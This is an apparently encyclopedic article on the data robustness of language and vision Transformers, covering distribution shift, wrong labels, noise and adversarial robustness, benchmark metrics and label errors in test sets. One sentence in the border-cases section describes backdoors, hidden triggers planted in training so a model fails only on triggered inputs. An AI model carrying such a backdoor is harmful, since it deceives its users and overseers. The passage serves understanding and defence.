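# Data Robustness of Language and Vision Transformers: Distribution Shift, Wrong Labels and Perturbed Training Data

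## Data robustness, noise robustness and adversarial robustness defined

Data robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps its performance when the data change. The test data may differ from the training data, as when a company trains a model on American product reviews and then runs it on British ones. The training data may also contain wrong labels, typing errors or blur. A related property, noise robustness, is how little a trained model's performance falls, on average, when random disturbances affect its inputs. Adversarial robustness is the model's performance under the worst disturbance an attacker can choose from an allowed set.

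All three kinds of robustness matter for Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models and many image classifiers. Developers train these networks on datasets too large to check item by item, and then use them on inputs nobody foresaw.

### From tokens to a prediction

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a learned list of numbers. It adds a second vector for the token's position, because nothing else in the design records word order.

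The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes them. From every token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, scales the results, and converts them with the softmax function into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

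$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. In "the bank raised its rates", attention can mix part of the vector for "rates" into the vector for "bank", which then encodes a lender rather than a riverbank. Through the same mixing, one misspelled word can alter the vectors of all the words around it.

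After the last layer, an output layer turns a final vector into probabilities. What it predicts depends on the kind of Transformer. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google, is an encoder: every token draws on the tokens to its left and to its right. For classification it places a special extra token in front of the text and uses only that token's final vector, $h$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the prediction as

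$$p(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}(W h+b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ a class such as "positive review", and $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Generative language models such as the GPT series let each token draw only on the tokens to its left. Their output layer gives a probability for every possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and repeats.

The Vision Transformer applies a Transformer to images, as BERT does to text. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed a Transformer square image patches in place of words. A 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that, with about 1.3 million training images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size, which are an older design with a built-in bias toward local patterns.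 With far larger training collections, it matched or beat them.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large general dataset. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the tokens, and trained BERT to predict them. In fine-tuning, they added a new output layer and trained all the weights further on labelled examples of one task, which took at most an hour on a single Google AI processor. Generative models can also be given a task without changing their weights. The user writes a prompt containing an instruction and perhaps some solved examples, and the model continues the text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this in-context learning. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically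 10 to 100. Faulty data can enter as garbled web text in pre-training, as wrong labels in fine-tuning, or as wrong examples in a prompt.

### Three ways for a distribution to shift

Statisticians describe a source of data by a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, the probability of meeting input $x$ together with label $y$. Distribution shift means that training data come from one distribution $P$ and test data from another, $Q$. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

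$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the common types of shift differ in which factor moves. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* has an everyday case of each.

In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$, the relation of label to input, stays the same. For example, a model that learned to classify cats and dogs from photographs might have to classify cartoons, where the same labels apply. In label shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change while $P(x\mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes. The same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so the correct label depends on the region.

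A model can get excellent test scores even when its data has a serious distribution shift. The textbook gives a firsthand example of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could rely on age, hormone levels and diet as much as on disease. According to the textbook, the resulting covariate shift was too extreme to correct by conventional methods.

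No model can withstand every shift. If the input distribution stayed the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, no learning method could detect the change from unlabelled test data. A claim of robustness to shift must therefore specify a particular $Q$, or at least a family of them.

### Four quantities

Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss: a number that grows as the prediction of a model with weights $\theta$ gets worse on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the ordinary risk, which is the average loss over a distribution:

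$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, here over pairs drawn from $P$. The weights $\theta_P$ result from training on $P$, and $\tilde P$ is a version of $P$ with wrong labels or corrupted inputs. A change added to an input is $\delta$, $\nu$ is a probability distribution over such changes, and $S$ is the set of changes an attacker can make.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example below |
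|---|---|---|
| Loss increase when the test distribution shifts | $R_Q(\theta_P)-R_P(\theta_P)$ | 0.20 |
| Loss increase on clean data after damaged training | $R_P(\theta_{\tilde P})-R_P(\theta_P)$ | 0.125 |
| Expected loss under random input noise | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\,[L(\theta_P,x+\delta,y)]$ | 0.05 |
| Expected worst-case loss | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta_P,x+\delta,y)]$ | 0.25 |

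The two loss increases measure data robustness, and smaller increases mean a more robust model. The noise formula measures noise robustness, and the worst-case formula measures adversarial robustness. Both formulas give a level of loss, so finding the fall in performance requires subtracting the ordinary risk $R_P(\theta_P)$ from each.

For example, a toy classifier labels film reviews using only a tone score $x$. A review is negative if its score is 6 or less and positive if it is 7 or more. On the training site, $P$, the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are equally common, and no review scores 5 or 6. The model predicts "positive" above a single cut-off and "negative" below it. Training picks the cut-off with the fewest errors, or the midpoint if a range of cut-offs ties. Here every cut-off between 4 and 7 makes no errors, so training picks 5.5. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for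 a right one, so the ordinary risk on $P$ is 0.

*Shifted test data.* A second site, $Q$, has milder reviewers, and the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 are equally common there. The model gets only the reviews scored 6 wrong, which are one in five, so its error rate increases by 0.20.

*Damaged training data.* Annotators on the first site mark every review at 7 as negative. Training on these labels moves the cut-off to 7.5, which fits them perfectly. On correctly labelled data, the new model misclassifies the reviews at 7, which make up one in eight, so its error rate rises by 0.125. If the annotators had spread the same number of mistakes evenly over all scores, then with enough data the cut-off would have stayed at 5.5 and the error rate would not have risen.

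Random noise here consists of typing errors that move each score by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one fifth, without changing the review's real verdict. With the original cut-off, a review at 4 fails only if it moves up by 2, and a review at 7 only if it moves down by 2. The expected loss is 2/8 × 1/5 = 0.05.

An attacker, who wants the model to fail, may choose any of the same five changes for each review. All reviews at 4 and at 7 now fail, so the loss is 2/8 = 0.25.

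The order of these numbers depends on the example. But when the random noise always stays within the attacker's set $S$, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss, because a maximum over a set is never smaller than an average over it.

The gap between noise robustness and adversarial robustness can be far wider for images than for a one-number review. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works out the case of a linear classifier on small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ added to each number. If the classifier fails on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture, the nearest failing picture is at a distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\mu=0.01$, that distance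 is about 0.23, while a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than one-twentieth the size of random noise that causes an error only 1% of the time.

Published formulas for adversarial robustness differ in ways that can change the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as the lowest accuracy over all small $\delta$, with the minimum outside the average. Read literally, this formula applies the same $\delta$ to every input. In the toy example, a shift of +2 causes errors only on the reviews at 4 and a shift of −2 only on those at 7, so the worst-case loss drops from 0.25 to 0.125. Mądry and colleagues put the maximum inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different $\delta$ for each input.

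Robustness measures also differ in whether they count wrong predictions or changed ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a separate "perturbation robustness", the probability that a small random change to the input leaves the prediction unchanged, whether or not it is correct. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) notes that the accepted definition for attacks, the smallest change that flips a prediction, does not carry over easily to random noise, and it also scores a model against its own noise-free prediction. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score on this kind of measure.

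### Border cases

Gaussian noise on test images is both random noise and a distribution shift. Ford and colleagues treat the noisy images as draws from a distribution $q$, separate from the clean distribution $p$. If $Q$ is the distribution of noisy inputs with their original labels, then $R_Q(\theta_P)$ equals the expected loss under random noise; in the toy example both are 0.05. Such a shift is not always a pure covariate shift. After the typing errors, one third of the reviews with a score of 5 are positive reviews that originally scored 7, so the relation between input and label has changed as well as the inputs.

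Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, would not call most image corruptions a distribution shift. They model the process that produces images, including weather, lighting and camera, and treat a corrupted image as a rare draw from the original distribution. For a street-sign classifier, snow in Egypt is such a draw, whereas moving to a country with different signs and scenery is a true shift. They acknowledge that this view assumes the original process can produce corrupted images. If it gives them zero probability, a test set full of them is a shift. The test score is the same on either view, but if snow was always a small part of $P$, the model was already failing on images from its own distribution, and its average accuracy did not show this.

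Wrong labels that someone plants on purpose are both data damage and an attack. If a rival had paid the annotators to mislabel the reviews at 7, the loss increase would still be 0.125, because the formula does not depend on intent. To find the most harm the rival could do, one would take the maximum of that increase over every $\tilde P$ the rival could produce. The attacker would then be choosing the training set rather than the test input.

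Even that maximum misses some attacks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker embeds during training to force particular failures. A backdoored model can perform normally on clean data and fail only on test inputs that contain the trigger.

### Unsettled names

Researchers do not agree on names for these properties. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that many papers use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) also gives an older sense from statistics, in which robust inference tolerates outliers and departures from the assumed form of the data. "Noise robustness" is ambiguous too. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flip random bits in the training inputs, keep the correct labels and test on clean inputs.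 They call success at this "noise-robust learning", although it is a kind of robustness to damaged training data, and they note that other work uses "noise robustness" for noise at test time.

Surveys divide robustness differently. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) splits it into adversarial and natural robustness, and lists "distribution shift" and "out-of-distribution data" as overlapping names for one condition. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, separate adversarial from out-of-distribution robustness. They describe adversarial robustness in terms of intentional manipulation, but also include ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes in that category.

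In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) divide image noise into adversarial, natural and system noise. System noise comes from small differences in the software that decodes and resizes pictures. Natural noise includes both ImageNet-C, whose blur, fog and pixel noise are synthetic, and ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Mondal and Jagtap use a single definition of robustness: consistent behaviour under noisy inputs, adversarial perturbations or distributional shifts.

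Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, say the lack of standard definitions makes studies hard to compare. Their scheme has seven overlapping dimensions, one of which covers both typing errors in a user's prompt and noise in the training data. In the toy example, those were separate faults. Typing errors at test time lowered accuracy by 0.05 without moving the cut-off, while mislabelled training reviews moved the cut-off and lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 0.125.

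## How robustness to shifts and wrong labels is measured

Measuring the effect of a distribution shift takes one trained model and two labelled test sets. The experimenter trains the model on data from $P$, fixes its weights, and scores it on fresh examples from $P$ and on examples from $Q$. Most papers report accuracy, the share of correct predictions, in place of loss. The basic result is then the accuracy drop:

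$$\text{drop}=\text{acc}_P(\theta_P)-\text{acc}_Q(\theta_P)$$

### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the test

Part of a drop may have nothing to do with the shift, because $Q$ may be harder for any model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, illustrate this with a model that learns to find wheat heads in pictures of European fields and then runs on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the American fields were the denser ones, even a model trained there would score lower. A cleaner comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set:

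$$\text{acc}_Q(\theta_Q)-\text{acc}_Q(\theta_P)$$

In the film-review example both formulas give 20 percentage points, since a model trained on the second site would put its cut-off at 6.5 and make no errors there. With real data, a fair version needs about as many labelled examples from $Q$ as from $P$, and these rarely exist. Where they can, Koh and colleagues compromise by training the comparison model on a mixture of $P$ and $Q$ and testing it on $Q$. On the wheat pictures that model scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without data from the test regions. Otherwise, they use fresh examples from $P$.

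Their benchmark, WILDS, contains ten datasets whose shifts arose in practice. Every example belongs to a domain $d$, such as the hospital, camera or reviewer it came from. Some of the datasets test on domains absent from training. In others, all the test domains occur in training but some are rare, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy,

$$\min_{d}\ \text{acc}_{P_d}(\theta),$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain $d$. The minimum matters because a rare group barely affects an average. On CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments to sort into toxic and non-toxic, a small Transformer called DistilBERT scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on its worst demographic group. For product reviews from thousands of users, a strict minimum would depend on a handful of reviews, so WILDS gives the accuracy at the 10th percentile of users: 53.8%, against an average of 71.9%. Neither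 gap isolates the shift, as the worst group may also be the hardest to classify.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. WILDS provides a separate validation set for this, with its own shift. For animal photographs, the training, validation and test pictures come from different cameras. Tuning on the test cameras would let information about $Q$ into the model. Koh and colleagues also use the settings chosen on the validation set for most in-distribution scores, which makes their measured gaps between in-distribution and shifted scores slightly too small.

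### Mean corruption error

Synthetic corruptions let the experimenter control the shift directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types cover noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as heavy compression. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers to disclose any such training.

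Write $e_f(c,s)$ for the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $e_A(c,s)$ for that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The corruption error adds up the model's five error rates and divides by AlexNet's total:

$$\text{CE}(f,c)=\frac{e_f(c,1)+\dots+e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1)+\dots+e_A(c,5)}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually given in percent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore changes the mCE more than one percentage point on fog.

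A model can improve its mCE just by getting better at clean images. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, write it with the subtraction at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}(f,c)=\frac{\sum_{s}\,[\,e_f(c,s)-e_f(\text{clean})\,]}{\sum_{s}\,[\,e_A(c,s)-e_A(\text{clean})\,]}$$

Suppose AlexNet's error is 40% on clean images and averages 80% in fog, while a newer model's is 20% and 64%. The newer model's corruption error is 64/80 = 0.80, an improvement. Its relative corruption error is 44/40 = 1.10, which is worse, because its error rose by 44 points in fog and AlexNet's rose by 40. In the first ImageNet-C results, corruption error also improved without a matching gain in relative robustness. ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, cut the clean error from 43.5% to 23.9% and had an mCE of 76.7, but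 Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets. ResNet-50's corruption error also varied widely around that average. It was 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the average error without the AlexNet weighting, alongside the mCE. It also notes that research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, so small differences between two papers' mCE values may not reflect a difference in robustness.

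### Effective robustness

Natural shifts have no severity dial and no agreed baseline such as AlexNet, but the confusion between accuracy and robustness is the same. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is better on the shifted data, yet the first loses much less. To judge such cases they asked what shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. They took 78 standard ImageNet models, trained without any technique meant to add robustness, and fitted a line to their two accuracies:

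$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\text{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $x$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, $\beta(x)$ is the expected accuracy on the shifted one, and $w$ and $b$ come from the fit. The logit function stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where accuracy has little room to move. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_Q(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_P(f))$$

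If the fit gave $w=1$ and $b=-0.5$, the expected shifted accuracies at 80% and 90% would be 70.8% and 84.5%. The first model would have an effective robustness of +4.2 points and the second would have −8.5 points.

A technique can have positive effective robustness and still lower accuracy on shifted data. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet-50 models, accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without the technique. Their accuracy had started lower and fallen less than expected. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy on shifted data, which they call relative robustness, and say that a technique should have positive values for both measures.

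The method depends on models lying near a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each pair of distributions, they trained many different models on $P$, tested each on $P$ and $Q$, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale. On ImageNet-V2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, a line explained 99.6% of the variance among 219 models. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it, which is why a model that does leave the line deserves attention.

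Other shifts do not show this regularity. In Camelyon17, where a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. ImageNet-A produces a bent line because its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while stronger ones improved steeply. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise in the training data, combined with input features irrelevant to the task, can make the two accuracies negatively correlated. A study that varies both label noise and distribution shift therefore has to check that the linear relationship holds before using it.

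### The choice of reference distribution

Another problem with effective robustness is that, when models have different training data, their ranking can depend on which test set is used as the reference. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with web captions, can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class, with no training on ImageNet's labels. Several papers reported that these models had unusually high effective robustness, taking ImageNet accuracy as $x$. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) questioned that choice by comparing ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line. With a test set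 drawn from YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet models had the higher effective robustness.

The reversal follows from the formula. A model scores lower on a reference set that doesn't match its training data. The low score gives a low expected accuracy under shift, and the model then beats the expectation. Shi and colleagues put both reference accuracies, $x$ and $y$, into the prediction, which turns the line into a plane:

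$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b$$

For CLIP models trained on LAION, a larger set of web images and captions, effective robustness averaged 5.96 points over four shifted tests when ImageNet was the only reference, and about 0 with both references. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions, adding the second reference raised the share of variance explained from 21.6% to 98.2%, much more than an extra variable usually does.

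Some of the disappearance is expected, because Shi and colleagues used the LAION models to fit the plane. The OpenCLIP models they downloaded and left out of the fit are a stricter test. For those trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. A CLIP model is still as accurate on drawings after the correction, but the explanation is now a difference in training data rather than a special ability to withstand shifts. The correction also requires knowing what each model trained on, which the developers of most large models keep private. For a model trained on much of the web, the "shifted" test images may no longer be unfamiliar.

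### Paired evaluation

All the scores so far reduce each test set to a single accuracy. When the shifted images are altered copies of the clean ones, as in ImageNet-C, we can also compare a model's predictions on each clean image and its altered copy. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these pairs of predictions into five states. The table shows the five states for two invented models whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The split between persistent and changed errors is arbitrary.

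| State | Clean image | Altered image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Correction | wrong | right | 0% | 15% |
| Persistent error | wrong | same wrong class | 12% | 3% |
| Changed error | wrong | another wrong class | 8% | 2% |
| Retained correctness | right | right | 75% | 60% |

Only the first two states affect the drop, which equals harmful flips minus corrections. The drop is 5 for both models (5 − 0 for model A and 20 − 15 for model B), but model A fails on one in sixteen of the images it used to get right, and model B on one in four. A user who had checked particular images would find many more changed results with model B than with model A.

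Confidence can also change without affecting accuracy. If a system accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person, an altered image can stay correctly classified but fall below the threshold. Even the counts of the five states do not show what happened to accepted predictions. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model correctly classifies two clean images with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. On the altered copies, one prediction is right with probability 0.6 and the other is wrong with probability 0.8. If the wrong prediction belongs to the first image, an accepted correct answer becomes an accepted error. If it belongs to the second, the first image goes to a person for checking. The counts are the same in both cases, with one harmful flip and one retained correct answer.

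Wei and colleagues also tested whether image-by-image results from synthetic tests can guide physical tests, which cost more. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images the model got right, applied nine synthetic corruptions at two severities, and ranked the images by the average probability the model still gave the right class. The physical test used photographs of the same images shown on a screen or printed on paper. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those on paper. Ranking by the model's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, and a random choice would find about 20%.

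The advantage depended on each image having its own score. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. Under severe conditions, the gain over clean confidence shrank to between one and three percentage points. It nearly vanished under extreme conditions, because most images fail there and no choice of 20% of the images can contain much more than 20% of the failures. The method also requires 18 extra predictions per image.

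### Damaged training data

Experiments on damaged training data vary the training set and keep the test set fixed and clean. The standard experiment has four steps.

1. Take a dataset with labels believed to be correct, and set aside a test set.
2. Damage a known share of the training set. For symmetric noise at rate $\eta$ with $K$ classes, each label switches to each of the other classes with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. For damaged inputs, blur the images or misspell the texts and leave the labels alone.
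3. Train the same model with the same settings on the clean and the damaged versions, saving a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each pass through the data.
4. Score every checkpoint on the clean test set, and report the best and the last for each noise rate.

The noise rate needs a precise definition because some programs draw the replacement label from all classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 40% then makes only 36% of the labels wrong.

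A model trained on wrong labels can score much lower at its last checkpoint than at its best one. Suppose a model reaches 93% accuracy after training on clean labels. When some labels are wrong, it peaks at 88% after ten passes through the data and ends at 74%. The wrong labels lower accuracy by 5 points at the peak and by 19 points at the end. The additional 14 points are lost by training too long, typically because the network memorises individual wrong labels. A paper that reports only the best checkpoint shows the accuracy achievable by someone who knows when to stop training. If the experimenter picked that checkpoint using the clean test set, the reported accuracy is also somewhat too high, because it is the largest of many scores that are each partly due to chance.

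In practice the validation set usually comes from the same source as the training set and has the same kind of errors. Under symmetric noise, a model with true accuracy $a$ will on average show an accuracy of

$$\tilde a=a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\frac{\eta}{K-1}.$$

The first term counts correct predictions whose labels stayed correct, and the second counts wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. With ten classes and 40% noise, true accuracies of 90% and 80% are measured as 54.4% and 48.9%. The better checkpoint still scores higher, but the gap is almost halved, so identifying it takes more validation data.

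Systematic errors are worse, because they can reverse the ranking of models. In the film-review example, the annotators marked every review at 7 as negative. If they labelled the validation set the same way, the damaged model with its cut-off at 7.5 would score 100%, and the correct model with its cut-off at 5.5 would score 87.5%. A model also learned annotators' mistakes in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned pages from litigation archives. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a review by seven annotators over about two years, which found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method that flags labels that differ from a trained model's predictions gave an estimate of only 2.0% to 6.0%. It found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels and missed the rest because the model confidently predicted the same wrong labels as the annotators.

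Results also vary with the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In label-noise experiments, the seed often also determines which labels are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) trains a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. Across the five runs it lists, the share of flagged labels that were really wrong ranged from 90.3% to 95.5%.

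Shifted test sets tend to magnify this variation. On CivilComments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy. The difference in worst-group accuracy between two single runs of the same method would then have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is larger than many published improvements. Averaging over more seeds does not always remove the spread between models. Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model on Camelyon17 and found that the models still differed widely.

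### Errors in test labels

All the protocols above rely on correct test labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult model predictions. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none from the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. Some of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, because any valid label for an image with several classes now counts as correct.

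ImageNet-C copies the original images and labels, so it has the same label errors. If these errors were symmetric, the formula for $\tilde a$ would apply, and a true drop of 20 points would appear as about 17.6. Real label errors are less regular and often involve classes that look alike, such as two species of snake. They also distort paired evaluation. A model that names the object correctly is marked wrong if the label is wrong, and if blur then changes its answer to that label, the change counts as a correction.

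Language benchmarks also contain errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists audits that found them in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and in tests that ask models to turn questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers can change which method ranks first.

Wrong labels do the most damage in test sets built to be hard. Their makers often keep the images that existing models get wrong, which include images where the model is right and the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet with the new labels. Of the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. These figures imply that keeping only the images all 66 classifiers got wrong would keep about 21% of the mislabelled images and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

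Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, a published test set of this type, had no correct label among the accepted answers. Wrong labels did not build up in the same way in ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear pictures after the filtering. One annotator judged 10% of a sample from that set to be mislabelled.

Correcting the labels can change a conclusion about robustness. On the full ImageNet-Hard benchmark, corrections raised the average effective robustness of 22 image-text models from −3.7 to +2.1 points. However, two AI judges made many of those corrections using candidate answers partly supplied by another image-text model, which may have favoured the models under test. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but remained negative.

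## How Vision Transformers respond to changed images

A Vision Transformer works on image patches, so damage to the image first changes the numbers inside single patches. With the usual 196 patches, each patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values for every pixel. The model converts the pixels $x_i$ of patch $i$ into a vector

$$z_i=Ex_i+p_i,$$

where $E$ is a learned matrix and $p_i$ encodes the patch's position. If damage changes the pixels by $\delta_i$, the vector moves by $E\delta_i$.

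Pixel noise moves all 196 patch vectors in unrelated directions. A grey square over a fifth of the picture hides about 39 patches and leaves most of the others unchanged. Blur removes fine detail within every patch but keeps the layout of the scene. A new style, such as a pencil drawing of a dog, replaces the textures and keeps much of the outline. Poor light often lowers contrast. If it halves the differences between pixels, it also halves the differences between the vectors $Ex_i$, and the patches become harder to tell apart.

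### From damaged patches to a wrong class

Attention can average such errors away or spread them. Suppose that each patch's value vector carries an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that attention gives patch $j$ the weight $w_j$. The error in the mixed vector then has the standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

Averaging 49 patches with equal attention weights reduces the error to a seventh of its original size, but putting all the weight on one patch doesn't reduce it. This calculation assumes fixed weights, although real noise also changes the queries and keys that determine them. Averaging doesn't help against blur, because every patch has lost the same kind of detail. Each layer also adds its result to the token's old vector, so some of the original error remains.

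The prediction flips only when the accumulated error is larger than the model's margin. Suppose the output layer gives "ambulance" a score of 4.0 and "van" a score of 3.2, a margin of 0.8. If snow lowers the "ambulance" score by 0.5 and raises the "van" score by 0.2, the scores become 3.5 and 3.4, and the model still predicts "ambulance". If heavier snow raises the "van" score by 0.4 instead, the scores become 3.5 and 3.6, and the model predicts "van".

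Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, tested the effect of occlusion by covering random squares in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared a large Vision Transformer, ViT L-16, with a model from Google's BiT family of enlarged ResNets. With half of each image covered, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and the BiT model's from 79% to 52%. With 5% covered, the losses were 0.7 and 3 points. Paul and Chen credit attention, which can draw on any uncovered part of the image from the first layer on. The BiT model uses convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, so it can combine information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. However, the two models were also trained differently, so the experiment cannot isolate attention as the cause.

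### What the ImageNet test sets change

Most of the evidence comes from five test sets that share ImageNet's classes.

| Test set | How its images differ from the original test photographs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | The same photographs with synthetic noise, blur, weather or digital damage |
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, for example because of fog or a partly hidden object |
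| ImageNet-R | Drawings, toys and other renditions of the objects |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the objects, collected online |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating the original procedure |

ImageNet-R changes textures and fine local detail, as *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) notes, so a model that relies on fur or feathers can no longer use those cues. ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. ImageNet-A's image selection puts ResNets at a disadvantage against any other design.

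### The early case for Transformers

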